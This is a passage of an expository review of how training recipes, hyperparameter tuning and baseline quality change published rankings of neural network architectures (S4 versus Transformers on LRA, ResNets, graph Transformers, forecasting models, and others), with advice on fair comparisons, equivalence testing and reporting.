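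In the third row, S4 trained from scratch scores 8.5 points lower with random starting values, although its layers and connections are the same. Starting values are part of the training procedure, even when designers derive them from the same theory as the layer. Some of the performance that published tables attribute to S4's structure therefore comes from its starting values. Pretraining makes up most of the difference, but S4 with random values still trails by 5.9 points on Path-X.

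### Locality from the training protocol

A Transformer can also acquire a preference for nearby positions during training, as Coser and colleagues found with self-pretraining. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) reports a similar effect from training on labels alone. They trained a small vision Transformer, which divides each picture into 64 square patches, under two protocols with the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The modern protocol added stronger augmentation, CutMix and softened labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

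An attention head's distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. Equal attention to every patch would give roughly 0.42. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, the most local head's distance fell from 0.316 under the basic protocol to 0.008 under the modern one, while accuracy rose from 48.53% to 63.38%.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez then tested all eight combinations of the three additions. The minimum distance was at most 0.024 in every combination with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every one without it. They suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify pictures using only parts of them, which rewards local features. Yet CutMix alone and stronger augmentation alone raised accuracy by almost the same amount, to 55.12% and 55.22%, so the gain in accuracy doesn't require this kind of locality.

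The most local head may also be less like a convolution than its low distance suggests. Adjacent patches are 0.101 apart on this scale, so an average distance of 0.008 means the head gives at least 92% of its weight to the patch itself and combines very little information from neighbours. The effect was weaker on the other two data sets, with minimum distances of 0.199 and 0.244 under the modern protocol. All results come from one small model and one random seed.

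### Differences that appear after pretraining

Training can also reveal architectural differences that a benchmark misses. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues, 2022) tuned eight efficient attention methods on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, where their average scores ranged only from 59.3% to 61.7%. The paper then pretrained a large Transformer with each method on the same collection of long documents and tested these models on practical tasks.

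On the three LRA tasks, Performer and attention restricted to neighbouring blocks differed by 0.4 points. On TriviaQA, which requires finding answers in long documents, Performer gave exactly the right answer to 24.5% of questions, while the block-restricted attention reached 68.1%. The gap was wider under the richer training regime, whereas the gap between S4 and the Transformer narrowed. The tasks changed along with the training, so the two effects can't be separated, but similar scores on LRA don't guarantee similar scores after large-scale pretraining.

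### Speed, memory and model size

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of computation. For a sequence of length L, a long convolution takes a number of steps proportional to L log L, while full attention makes L² comparisons. For the 65,536 pixels of the larger Path-X images, L² is about 4.3 billion and L log₂ L is about 1 million. The difference in running time is smaller than this ratio, because the two kinds of step take different amounts of work and graphics processors handle attention efficiently.

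Architecture still affected speed and memory use. Amos and colleagues limited most training runs to 24 hours on one graphics processor, but allowed Transformers up to five days on four processors for Path-X and Speech Commands. Zimerman and Wolf list MEGA as 2.9 times as fast as a Transformer on 4,000-byte reviews, with 31% of the peak memory. Newer attention implementations avoid storing the full table of attention weights, which may reduce MEGA's memory advantage.

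S4 also needs fewer parameters than the Transformer for similar accuracy on Image. After pretraining, S4 scored 86.39% with 300,000 parameters, while the Transformer needed 10 million to reach 86.54%.

### When a from-scratch ranking is useful

Data efficiency helps someone who has few labelled examples and can't pretrain. In small models, S4's advantage can remain after pretraining. The table shows Image scores for S4 without pretraining and for a pretrained Transformer.

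| Parameters | S4, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 81.36 | 74.43 |
| 300,000 | 83.63 | 76.36 |
| 1 million | 84.81 | 84.83 |
| 3 million | 88.65 | 86.04 |
| 10 million | 85.73 | 86.54 |

Someone building a classifier for a small device would do better with S4 at the two smallest sizes, and could also skip pretraining.

It makes more sense to rely on from-scratch rankings when pretraining is not possible, for example because the sequences are too long for the available hardware. Scarce data alone is a weaker reason, because pretraining helped S4 more as its training set shrank.

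The ranking also has to come from data like the user's own. An architecture's data efficiency depends on the task and the form of supervision, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that these changed the amount of data the Transformer needed by a factor of more than 1,000. S4 scores almost 20 points higher than Mamba on LRA, so a user relying on that benchmark would choose S4. But Mamba's content-based forgetting, which hurts its performance on rows of pixels, is one of the reasons it suits language.

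## Evidence from graphs, images, language and forecasting

LRA could be an extreme case, because its training sets are small and its baseline scores stayed at their 2020 values for years. Several groups in other fields have also retrained older models with better settings. Many reported leads over them shrank or reversed, but some remained and one grew.

### Recurrent language models

In 2017 the LSTM was the standard network for modelling language, but newer recurrent designs had overtaken it on common benchmarks. These benchmarks measure perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

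Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two successors. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) passes its state through several layers at each word, and NAS is a cell that an automated search produced. They fixed the parameter count, data and optimiser, and used the same automatic tuner to choose each model's learning rate, weight decay, dropout rates and embedding size. The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small text collection, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

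| Model | Best earlier result | Retuned | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The RHN went from leading the LSTM by 3.6 to trailing it by 3.9. Melis and colleagues judged a gap of 1.0 reliable, based on repeated runs with different seeds. They think the RHN gained less because its designers had already tuned it more, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development".

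Using settings tuned for another data set hurt results as much as choosing a poor architecture. On WikiText-2, which is about twice the size of Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. That difference of 10.4 is slightly larger than the gap of 9.7 between the best LSTM (65.9) and the RHN (75.6).

Melis and colleagues conclude that the three designs are closely matched, but the RHN's WikiText-2 result fits poorly with this, as it trails by nearly ten times the reliable difference. On a third data set, the retuned RHN fell slightly short of its published score, probably because they trained it for only about a tenth as long. Transformers replaced all three designs in most language modelling within a few years, so the study now matters mainly as an early example of a retuned baseline.

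### Image classification with newer recipes

The ResNet dates from 2015 and served as a baseline for years, often with its original training recipe. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated the recipe for a 200-layer version, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing the network. Two small architectural changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement.

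That share depends partly on the order in which Bello and colleagues added the changes. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points at first, because the network overfitted, and helped only with more regularisation. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points until they reduced the weight decay, which raised it by 1.5 points. They tested the architectural changes only with the finished training recipe.

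Wightman and colleagues applied the recipe they had developed for ResNet-50 to many other networks without adapting it.

| Network | Published | With the ResNet-50 recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 80.4 | +4.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 82.0 | +3.7 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3 | 80.7 | +1.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1 | 77.0 | −0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9 | 81.6 | −1.3 |
| ViT-B (a vision Transformer) | 81.8 | 80.4 | −1.4 |

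The networks with the oldest recipes gained most. EfficientNets, which appeared in 2019, already had a modern recipe and gained nothing.

ResNet-50-D shows how a real architectural improvement can look much larger than it is. It changes a few of the layers in ResNet-50 that reduce the image's resolution. Its published lead over ResNet-50 was 3.2 points, but its designers had also added label smoothing (softened labels) and mixup (blended pairs of images). When both networks use the same training recipe, the lead is 0.3 points, or 0.4 and 0.6 with two shorter recipes. Bello and colleagues measured a gain of 0.5 points from the same change to the 200-layer network. Wightman and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across 100 seeds, so these four consistent gains are probably real, but each is less than a fifth of the published lead.

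EfficientNet-B4 led ResNet-152 by 4.6 points. It trails by 0.4 points when both are trained with the ResNet recipe, but that isn't a fair test of EfficientNet-B4. It leads by 0.5 points when each network's best score is used, which for ResNet-152 is 82.4% with extra regularisation. EfficientNet-B4 has less than a third of ResNet-152's parameters but processes about half as many images per second.

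For a closer comparison, Wightman and colleagues developed separate training recipes for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of similar size, but used the same number of epochs and batch size for both.

| Recipe tuned for | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.6 | ResNet-50 by 0.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.2 | 80.4 | DeiT-S by 1.2 |

Each network scores higher than the other under its own training recipe. DeiT-S's best score is 0.5 points above the other network's best. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images, DeiT-S leads under both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points.

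### Graph Transformers

Message-passing networks update each node of a graph from its neighbours, so information travels one link per layer. Graph Transformers let every node attend to every other node. The Long Range Graph Benchmark, released in 2022, tests whether models can use information from distant nodes. In its first results, graph Transformers clearly outperformed message-passing networks.

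In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retuned three message-passing networks and the graph Transformer GPS in the same way, within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 parameters. On Peptides-func, where models predict properties of small proteins, GPS had led the best message-passing network by 65.35 to 60.69 in average precision. After retuning, GPS scored 65.34 and the best message-passing network scored 68.60.

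On the related Peptides-struct task, the lowest error among message-passing models fell from 0.336 to 0.246, slightly below GPS's 0.251. Almost all of the improvement came from replacing a one-layer output with a two-layer one. Tönshoff and colleagues count this as a hyperparameter, though it is strictly a small change of architecture. GPS hardly benefited, since each of its layers can already process information about the whole graph. The original gap was therefore weak evidence about the value of attention between distant nodes.

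GPS kept its lead on two data sets that turn photographs into graphs of small image regions, even after Tönshoff and colleagues tuned the models and rescaled the input features, which differed by orders of magnitude. The lead shrank from 8.8 to 5.6 points on PascalVOC-SP but grew from 7.7 to 9.6 on COCO-SP. The unscaled inputs had worsened every model's results, so correcting them didn't especially favour the baselines.

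On the fifth task, predicting which distant atoms in a molecule touch, the ranking depended on the scoring rule. Tuning removed GPS's slight lead under the original rule. The lead returned when Tönshoff and colleagues rescored the same predictions, excluding links from an atom to itself.

They suggest that the leads disappeared either because the tasks don't need long-range information or because graph Transformers are no better at using it. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* with a formal measure of range, which they used to examine to what extent common graph tasks and models are long-range. Miralles-González and colleagues have similar doubts about LRA.

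### Medical image segmentation

In segmentation, a model marks the outline of an organ or tumour in a scan. nnU-Net, released in 2018, automatically configures a convolutional network called a U-Net for each data set. Many later papers reported that Transformers or Mamba layers did better. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (*nnU-Net Revisited*, 2024) trained these models from scratch on six data sets, with one graphics processor per run and a common rule for choosing settings. The scores below are Dice scores averaged over the six data sets. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct region and has a maximum of 100.

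| Model | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt (L, k3) | Convolutional | 88.12 |
| nnU-Net, largest residual version | Convolutional | 87.58 |
| U-Mamba with the Mamba layers off | Convolutional | 87.07 |
| U-Mamba, Mamba layers in the middle | Mamba | 87.05 |
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.77 |
| CoTr | Transformer and convolution | 85.83 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 83.74 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 83.05 |

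U-Mamba beats the original nnU-Net, but it scores the same with its Mamba layers switched off. It also adds residual connections, which let information skip layers, and the paper left out a comparison that separated the two changes. Tuning would not have revealed this, because the baseline also lacked the residual connections.

The training framework had a larger effect than any of these designs. On kidney tumours, SwinUNETR scored 81.27 in nnU-Net's framework and 52.82 in Auto3DSeg, a rival framework.

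Isensee and colleagues maintain nnU-Net. They mostly used each competitor's default settings instead of tuning all the models equally, so some Transformers might do better with more tuning. They also state that the advantage of convolutional networks applies to training from scratch on limited data. The data sets have 30 to 1,251 cases, and LRA's Transformers recovered in a similar situation after pretraining. MedNeXt modestly outperforms the largest nnU-Net with about the same training time. Isensee and colleagues attribute part of MedNeXt's advantage to the image resolution it uses.

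### Time series forecasting

Papers on long-term forecasting often report that a new model is the most accurate. The PatchTST paper reported that its model had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of comparisons, and the TimeXer paper reported 85.7% for its own. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested both models along with DLinear, iTransformer and TimeMixer. Lorenzo Brigato also led the study of small image sets. They gave each model 40 tuning trials on each of 14 data sets and three final runs with different seeds.

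The five models' average ranks by squared error fell between 2.93 and 3.21, and equally good models would each average 3. iTransformer had the lowest average error at 0.57, ahead of TimeXer at 0.71, but its lead came from a single data set of brain signals, MotorImagery. Without it, the two models' errors were about 0.483 and 0.486. Brigato and colleagues also removed one forecast length at a time on six of the data sets. TimeXer won in two cases, and DLinear and iTransformer in one each.

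Tuning explains some of the reported wins. On weather data, it cut DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. Earlier comparisons had given every model the last 96 measurements for fairness, although DLinear's designers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) found that, on one data set, DLinear did best with 512 or 720 past values, whereas TimeMixer did best with only 96 at one forecast length.

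Brigato and colleagues added a model of their own, iPatch, and found no significant difference among the six models' ranks (p = 0.95). This doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because 14 data sets give the test little power and ranks don't show how much better one model is than another. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error was 1.69, less than half of any competitor's, and it kept its lead when the models were tuned equally. iTransformer attends across the signals in a recording, which may help on that data set, but Brigato and colleagues found no general link between the similarity of the signals and iTransformer's performance.

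Their evidence that iPatch improves on iTransformer is also weaker than it looks. iPatch did better on 11 of 14 data sets, for which they report p = 0.05, but comparing six models involves 15 pairs, so one such result could easily occur by chance. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks, and reached the same general conclusion.

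### Large language models with tuned learning rates

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, provides the best evidence that an architectural lead can survive careful tuning. The study covers 64 language models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained every model fully at its best two or three. Models of the same size had the same depth, width and training data.

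One group of runs tested Canon layers, which give each position direct access to the three positions before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, and training sets the weights w. Adding these layers to a Transformer increased its parameters by less than 0.2%. The modified Transformer also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each attention head. Its average score on 13 benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and its worst run beat the ordinary Transformer's best run in all four combinations of model size and training length. Allen-Zhu promotes Canon layers and ran few repeats, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be due to luck.

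These gains were hard to detect in smaller experiments. An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports that noise often dominates comparisons of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The later runs used better text and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu can't say which made the gains visible.

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) also lost its lead over gated linear attention (GLA) after Allen-Zhu equalised their memory and improved both models, then added Canon layers. Both are recurrent models that store information in a fixed-size matrix. GLA lets old contents fade and adds new ones, while GDN first checks what the matrix already returns and writes only a correction. By default, GDN's memory is 1.5 times as large as GLA's.

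| Parameters | GDN's lead without Canon | GDN's lead with Canon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Allen-Zhu suggests that GDN's correction rule mostly helped it combine neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. GDN still leads by about a point at the two larger sizes on MMLU, a knowledge test, but scores vary by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints.

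The Transformers' lead in retrieval was much larger. Each model read five statements giving people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and then had to recall the first person's year. Every model scored at least 99.1% without the unrelated text, but the results for the 8-billion-parameter models were very different with 2,000 tokens of it.

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | Recall with 2,000 extra tokens |
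|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | Above 97 |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | Above 97 |
| GLA with Canon | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| GDN with Canon | 68.2 | 68.2 |

The recurrent models score slightly higher on the usual benchmarks but about 30 points lower on recall. At the two smaller sizes, they were tuned over three learning rates instead of two and trained on longer passages, which should have helped them.

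Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba could solve associative recall with a better learning rate. This seems to contradict the result here, but they trained their models directly on the recall task, while Allen-Zhu's had to learn the skill from ordinary text. Memory size is probably not the obstacle, since five names and years need little space. Allen-Zhu thinks the recurrent models learn the skill more slowly, and that much longer training or different data might still narrow the gap. Tuning the learning rate did not remove the lead, but the lead may depend on other parts of the training procedure.

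### When a lead survives

The new lead equals the old lead plus the new model's gain from retraining, minus the baseline's gain. The first row below is in perplexity and the others are in points. In the graph rows, the baseline is the best message-passing network before and after tuning. The last row uses each network's best score.

| Comparison | Old lead | New model's gain | Baseline's gain | New lead |
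|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHN over LSTM, Penn Treebank | 3.6 | 3.2 | 10.7 | −3.9 |
| GPS over message passing, Peptides-func | 4.7 | 0.0 | 7.9 | −3.3 |
| GPS over message passing, PascalVOC-SP | 8.8 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| GPS over message passing, COCO-SP | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-50-D over ResNet-50 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B4 over ResNet-152 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The baseline's training recipe seems to matter most. A new model's lead shrinks when it already has good settings and the baseline doesn't, as with EfficientNet and ResNet. The lead can persist when both models have the same flaw, as on COCO-SP, or when both start from well-chosen settings, as with Canon layers.

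The size of a claimed gap alone is a poor guide to whether it will persist. S4's 30-point lead on LRA nearly disappeared, while the gain of about one point from Canon layers persisted. A large gap is convincing only if it exceeds what better training could plausibly add to the baseline, which can be a lot when the baseline is old or untuned.

The training regime has more influence when the data set is small, because regularisation then matters more. On Penn Treebank, removing one form of dropout worsened the larger LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5, a bigger change than replacing the LSTM with an RHN. But more data can also reveal differences between architectures. Language models that looked alike when trained on 100 billion tokens differed when trained on a trillion.

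Architectures' leads also seem to last longer on tasks that depend on a specific mechanism, such as retrieving a fact from the input, than on averages over many benchmarks. The evidence is limited, and MotorImagery fits this pattern only loosely.

We can't estimate from these studies how often published leads are false. Researchers are more likely to spend months retraining a baseline when they suspect it is weak, so the published re-evaluations probably include more reversals than a random sample of architecture papers would.

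## How to run a fair comparison of architectures

### Three meanings of "fair"

Some researchers call a comparison fair when every model is trained with the same optimiser, schedule, regularisation and number of steps. The best argument for this shared recipe is that only the architecture differs, so only the architecture can have caused a gap in results, and nobody can tune their own model harder than the others. But the result holds only under that recipe, as Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* with a small change to a convolutional image network. They reduced the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) in its last block from 2 pixels to 1. They then trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with two common optimisers, Nesterov momentum and AdamW, and picked the best learning rate from a sweep. The table gives test errors in percent.

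| Recipe | Stride 2 | Stride 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76 | 7.26 | +3.50 |
| AdamW | 4.07 | 4.20 | +0.13 |
| Nesterov with warm-up | 3.80 | 3.78 | −0.02 |

The new stride seems to almost double the error with the first recipe, but the two versions perform equally well with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 1,000 steps. We can therefore use a shared recipe to find out which architecture works better in a training set-up that nobody plans to change.

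Another approach is to search for the best training recipe for each model, using the same search budget for all of them. This comes closest to the performance a competent user would get, since few people would train a model with settings chosen for a different one, but the result depends on the size of the budget and what the search includes. Dahl and colleagues compared two versions of a translation Transformer that differ only in where they normalise their vectors, running 100 random trials for each version and optimiser. With AdamW, the better version's best score was 0.52 points higher on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. In simulated searches of 20 trials, its average lead was 1.36 points. With Nesterov momentum, the corresponding leads were 2.97 and 8.87 points. An equal-budget comparison therefore shows which architecture is better for someone with the same tuning budget and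 choice of optimisers.

A third group, including Amos and colleagues, prefers to compare models after pretraining because most people who use large models train them that way. This comparison suits someone who will pretrain anyway, but it can hide an advantage in data efficiency. Pretraining also has its own settings, such as the fraction of elements hidden, so researchers still have to decide whether to use the same settings for every model or tune them for each one.

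### Tuning as part of the method

Dahl and colleagues built AlgoPerf, a benchmark that fixes the networks and data and measures how quickly different training algorithms reach a target error. Architecture benchmarks compare networks instead, but they have the same tuning problem. Dahl and colleagues argue that a published training algorithm is only a template, because nobody can run it without either setting its hyperparameters to specific values or following a procedure for finding them. Since different procedures give the same template very different results, the procedure and its search ranges have to count as part of the method.

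To test this, they tuned AdamW on eight tasks with two sets of ranges, one inside the other. The narrow ranges for the learning rate and the weight decay each spanned a factor of 25. The broad set spanned a factor of 4,000 for the learning rate and 400,000 for the weight decay, and also let one momentum setting vary. In simulated searches of 20 trials, the narrow ranges gave better results on all eight tasks. Only about 10% of random draws from the broad ranges fall inside both narrow ones, so a 20-trial search tries about two such combinations.

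Two of the tasks were ImageNet classification, one with a ResNet-50 and one with a vision Transformer (ViT), so the results show how search ranges affect an architecture comparison. With narrow ranges, the median validation errors were 23.26% for the ResNet-50 and 21.99% for the ViT. With broad ranges, they were 24.33% and 23.62%.

| Ranges for ResNet-50 | Ranges for the ViT | Leader |
|---|---|---|
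| Narrow | Narrow | ViT by 1.26 |
| Broad | Broad | ViT by 0.72 |
| Broad | Narrow | ViT by 2.34 |
| Narrow | Broad | ResNet-50 by 0.36 |

(The quartiles printed beside the ViT's narrow-range median don't fit it and suggest 22.12% instead, which would change two of the leads by about 0.1 points.)

Every search in this table had 20 trials, but changing only the search ranges can reverse the ranking. Reporting "20 trials per model" therefore doesn't show that a paper treated the models equally.

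By the same argument, a results table for architectures compares "S4, tuned with this search" with "the Transformer, tuned with that one". Researchers can still learn about S4 itself by repeating the comparison with several training procedures. If its lead persists, the architecture is the most likely cause. Dahl and colleagues also think that weak baselines are a worse problem for training algorithms than for models compared on a single task, where a long tradition of competitions has at least produced common rules.

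### From the claim to a strong baseline

The first step is to write down the claim, including the tasks, the amount of data, the training regime and the measure of success. "S4 is better than the Transformer" is too vague to test, but a comparison could test the claim that "S4 is more accurate than a Transformer of equal size when both train from scratch on the LRA tasks, after 20 tuning trials each".

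What researchers should tune for also depends on the claim. Dahl and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 for 186,666 and for 233,333 steps and got median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. Someone who took the longer run from a paper about accuracy as a baseline for speed could report a 20% saving in steps without improving anything. If the claim is about long-range ability, the choice of tasks matters more. Miralles-González and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks, in which researchers can set the distance between the relevant elements, because language tasks that require distant information are hard to build cheaply.

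Researchers should also decide in advance which components belong to the architecture. Positional encodings, normalisation layers and special starting values are all debatable, and researchers who wait until they have seen the results may be tempted to make whichever choice helps.

The next step is to rerun each baseline in the same code as the new model and check the result against its published score. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) searched for promising schemes that give different layers different learning rates, judging each scheme by its gain over accuracies stored in a model library. For the four networks the search selected, the stored accuracies averaged 12.8 points below those of freshly trained baselines, so an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. For 13 networks the search hadn't selected, stored and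 fresh scores differed by only 1.4 points on average. A search for large gains over stored baselines tends to select networks whose stored scores are too low.

Researchers should decide beforehand how closely a rerun baseline must match the earlier result. Vysyaraju and colleagues required each tuned baseline to beat its untuned version and to come within two points of the best result from an earlier automated search. ConvNeXt failed this check with the original optimiser, so they changed the optimiser for its baseline. When a rerun falls short, the cause may be a small detail. Dahl and colleagues mention an earlier effort to match a ResNet-50 result, in which success depended on the starting scale of some normalisation layers and on leaving certain weights out of the regularisation. The data can also differ, as *FLARE* reports for two of its physics data sets.

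Matching the baseline's old score is only the minimum, because that score may come from poor training. The baseline should next receive every measure against overfitting used on the new model. Dahl and colleagues describe how easily researchers can get this wrong by accident. If the baseline reduces its training loss faster than the new model, it may need more regularisation, and if both get the same weak regularisation, the baseline will overfit and the new model will win. In Vysyaraju and colleagues' study, a layerwise scheme beat ConvNeXt's untuned baseline by 3.4 points after 100 epochs but fell 2.37 points short of the tuned one.

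Standardising such measures across a benchmark, as Miralles-González and colleagues recommend, would remove most arguments about which model received help. The measures would still need tuning. On Pathfinder, for example, they advise adjusting the amount of augmentation to how readily the model overfits. A benchmark could therefore fix the list of measures and let each team tune the strength of each within the search budget. It should also keep a from-scratch score for users who care about data efficiency.

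### Search, final runs and the test set

Before the hyperparameter search begins, researchers should publish or at least record the ranges, the number of trials, the sampling method and the rule for choosing a winner. They can find sensible ranges by giving each model the same small number of pilot runs, which count towards the budget. If the best setting then lies at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow, and they should extend it and give every model the same number of extra trials.

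Each task needs its own search. Dahl and colleagues measured the cost of skipping this by looking for the single setting that did best across all eight tasks. With h standing for one of 100 candidate settings and w for a task, they computed

Φ = min_h max_w |val(w, h) − best(w)| / |best(w)|

where val(w, h) is the validation result and best(w) the best result any of the candidates achieved on that task. Φ was 0.169 for the least sensitive of four optimisers and 0.239 for the most sensitive. So even the best compromise was at least 16.9% worse than separate tuning on some task. The figure is relative, so an error of 20% would rise to at least 23.4%.

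Researchers should use validation data to make every choice, including the choice of checkpoint. LRA's Text task has no official validation set, so they have to take one from the 25,000 training reviews. If they set aside 2,500, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points at 87% accuracy, which is small enough to reject poor settings but too large to separate the best few.

The winning settings then need runs with new seeds. The winning trial shouldn't count among them, because it won partly by luck. Failed runs should stay in the results. Vysyaraju and colleagues stopped any run that was still performing at chance after one epoch, and reported these runs instead of replacing them.

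Finally, the researchers evaluate the chosen checkpoints once on the test set. If they later find a bug and have to test again, they should report both results and explain the correction.

These rules don't cover the tuning that happens before a project has a protocol. Dahl and colleagues point out that someone who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks and finds one that works "without much tuning" has tuned by choosing the method. They wouldn't object if the method also worked on new tasks, so they added altered versions of their own tasks to AlgoPerf. An architecture paper could similarly reserve one task, or an altered version of one, until the design is final.

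### What a full comparison costs

Suppose a group wants to know whether S4's lead over the Transformer depends on the training regime. It compares two architectures under two regimes, from scratch and with measures against overfitting, on the five LRA tasks without Path-X. That gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations, or cells. With 20 search trials and 5 final seeds in each cell, the group needs

20 × 20 + 20 × 5 = 400 + 100 = 500 runs

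or 100 runs per task. The tasks differ greatly in cost. At the speed Coser and colleagues measured for their Transformer, 100 passes take about 32 hours on ListOps and 1.6 hours on Image. If every run took that long, ListOps would occupy one graphics processor for 133 days and Image for 6.5. A regime with a separate pretraining stage would cost more. Several label-stage trials could share one pretrained network during the search, but the final runs should repeat the pretraining, because otherwise their spread leaves out part of the variation.

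Most groups will have to cut something, and each cut costs them a claim.

| Cut | Runs left | Claim lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 final seeds instead of 5 | 460 | That two close models are equivalent within a narrow margin |
| 3 tasks instead of 5 | 300 | Anything about the omitted tasks or the benchmark average |
| 8 trials instead of 20 | 260 | That each score is near the model's best |
| One regime instead of two | 250 | That the gap does or doesn't depend on training |
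| Copied scores for one architecture | 250 | That the architecture, and not the set-up, caused the gap |
| Tuning on one task only | 180 | That the settings suit each model on the other four |

ListOps is probably the best task to drop first. Dropping it would save by far the most time, and its scores are the least precise because it has 2,000 test items. But the group would lose its only task with nested structure, on which Transformers and S4 both still have much room to improve.

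Cutting final seeds saves only 40 runs, and how many seeds the group needs depends on the size of the effect. In the published results, S4's lead changed by 11 to 13 points between regimes, and one seed per cell would be enough to confirm a change that large. Copying a baseline saves 250 runs but defeats the main purpose of the experiment, so it should be the last resort.

Shorter search runs also save time. In experiments by Vysyaraju and colleagues, a one-epoch test ranked three learning-rate schemes in the same order as ten epochs did for five of six networks. But the average effect of the schemes changed from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 2.6. Short runs can therefore help choose settings for one architecture, but measuring the gap between architectures requires full-length runs.

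### Testing for equivalence

Several results in this field amount to saying that two architectures are about equally good. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. Researchers need an equivalence test, in which they first choose a margin δ, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They may claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and +δ, or roughly if

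|gap| + 1.645 × standard error < δ

Amos and colleagues' pretrained S4 led their pretrained Transformer by an average of 0.07 points over five tasks. If those were single runs and each task's score varied by 1 point between seeds, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.72 points and an interval from −1.1 to 1.3. That interval would support equivalence within 1.5 points but not within 1. With five seeds for each model and task, the standard error would fall to about 0.44, and the same gap would support equivalence within 1 point. More seeds wouldn't reduce the error much further, because every seed uses the same test examples.

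A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Vysyaraju and colleagues found that layerwise schemes scored 0.19 points below the tuned baseline on GoogLeNet and 0.49 points below it on DenseNet. Both differences were statistically significant, but also equivalent to zero within a margin of 1.53 points, which they had set in advance as the standard deviation of 15 repeated runs. Setting the margin in advance is good practice, but basing it on noise gives a group with less stable training a wider margin and so makes equivalence easier to claim. A better margin is the smallest gap that would change someone's choice of model.

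### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if the paper gives them:

- the search ranges for each model, and how the researchers drew the trials;
- the number of trials per model, including pilot runs and failures;
- the chosen settings for every model and task;
- training accuracy as well as test accuracy, which helps to tell overfitting from failed optimisation;
- the hardware, the time per run and the total computing time;
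- the number of seeds and the score from each one;
- the source of every copied number, including the version of the paper, since S4 alone has two published sets of LRA scores.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a more general checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Its 32 items are for studies that use machine learning to answer scientific questions, not for papers that propose new methods, though Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of it could help there too. The most useful item for baselines is a detailed description of every model trained, not only the winning one. Such descriptions let other people notice when a baseline is weak. Other items cover the exact version of the code, the computing infrastructure and a script that reproduces every reported result. That script would have to include any baselines the researchers ran, which Mukhtar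 and colleagues found missing from most repositories in their survey.

### Questions for a published table

The LRA table in *LUNA* is a good one to practise on. The paper proposes a form of attention that scales linearly with sequence length and compares it with 17 other models. The new model has the highest average over five tasks, at 65.44%, ahead of LOTFormer at 62.9% and the ordinary Transformer at 58.14%.

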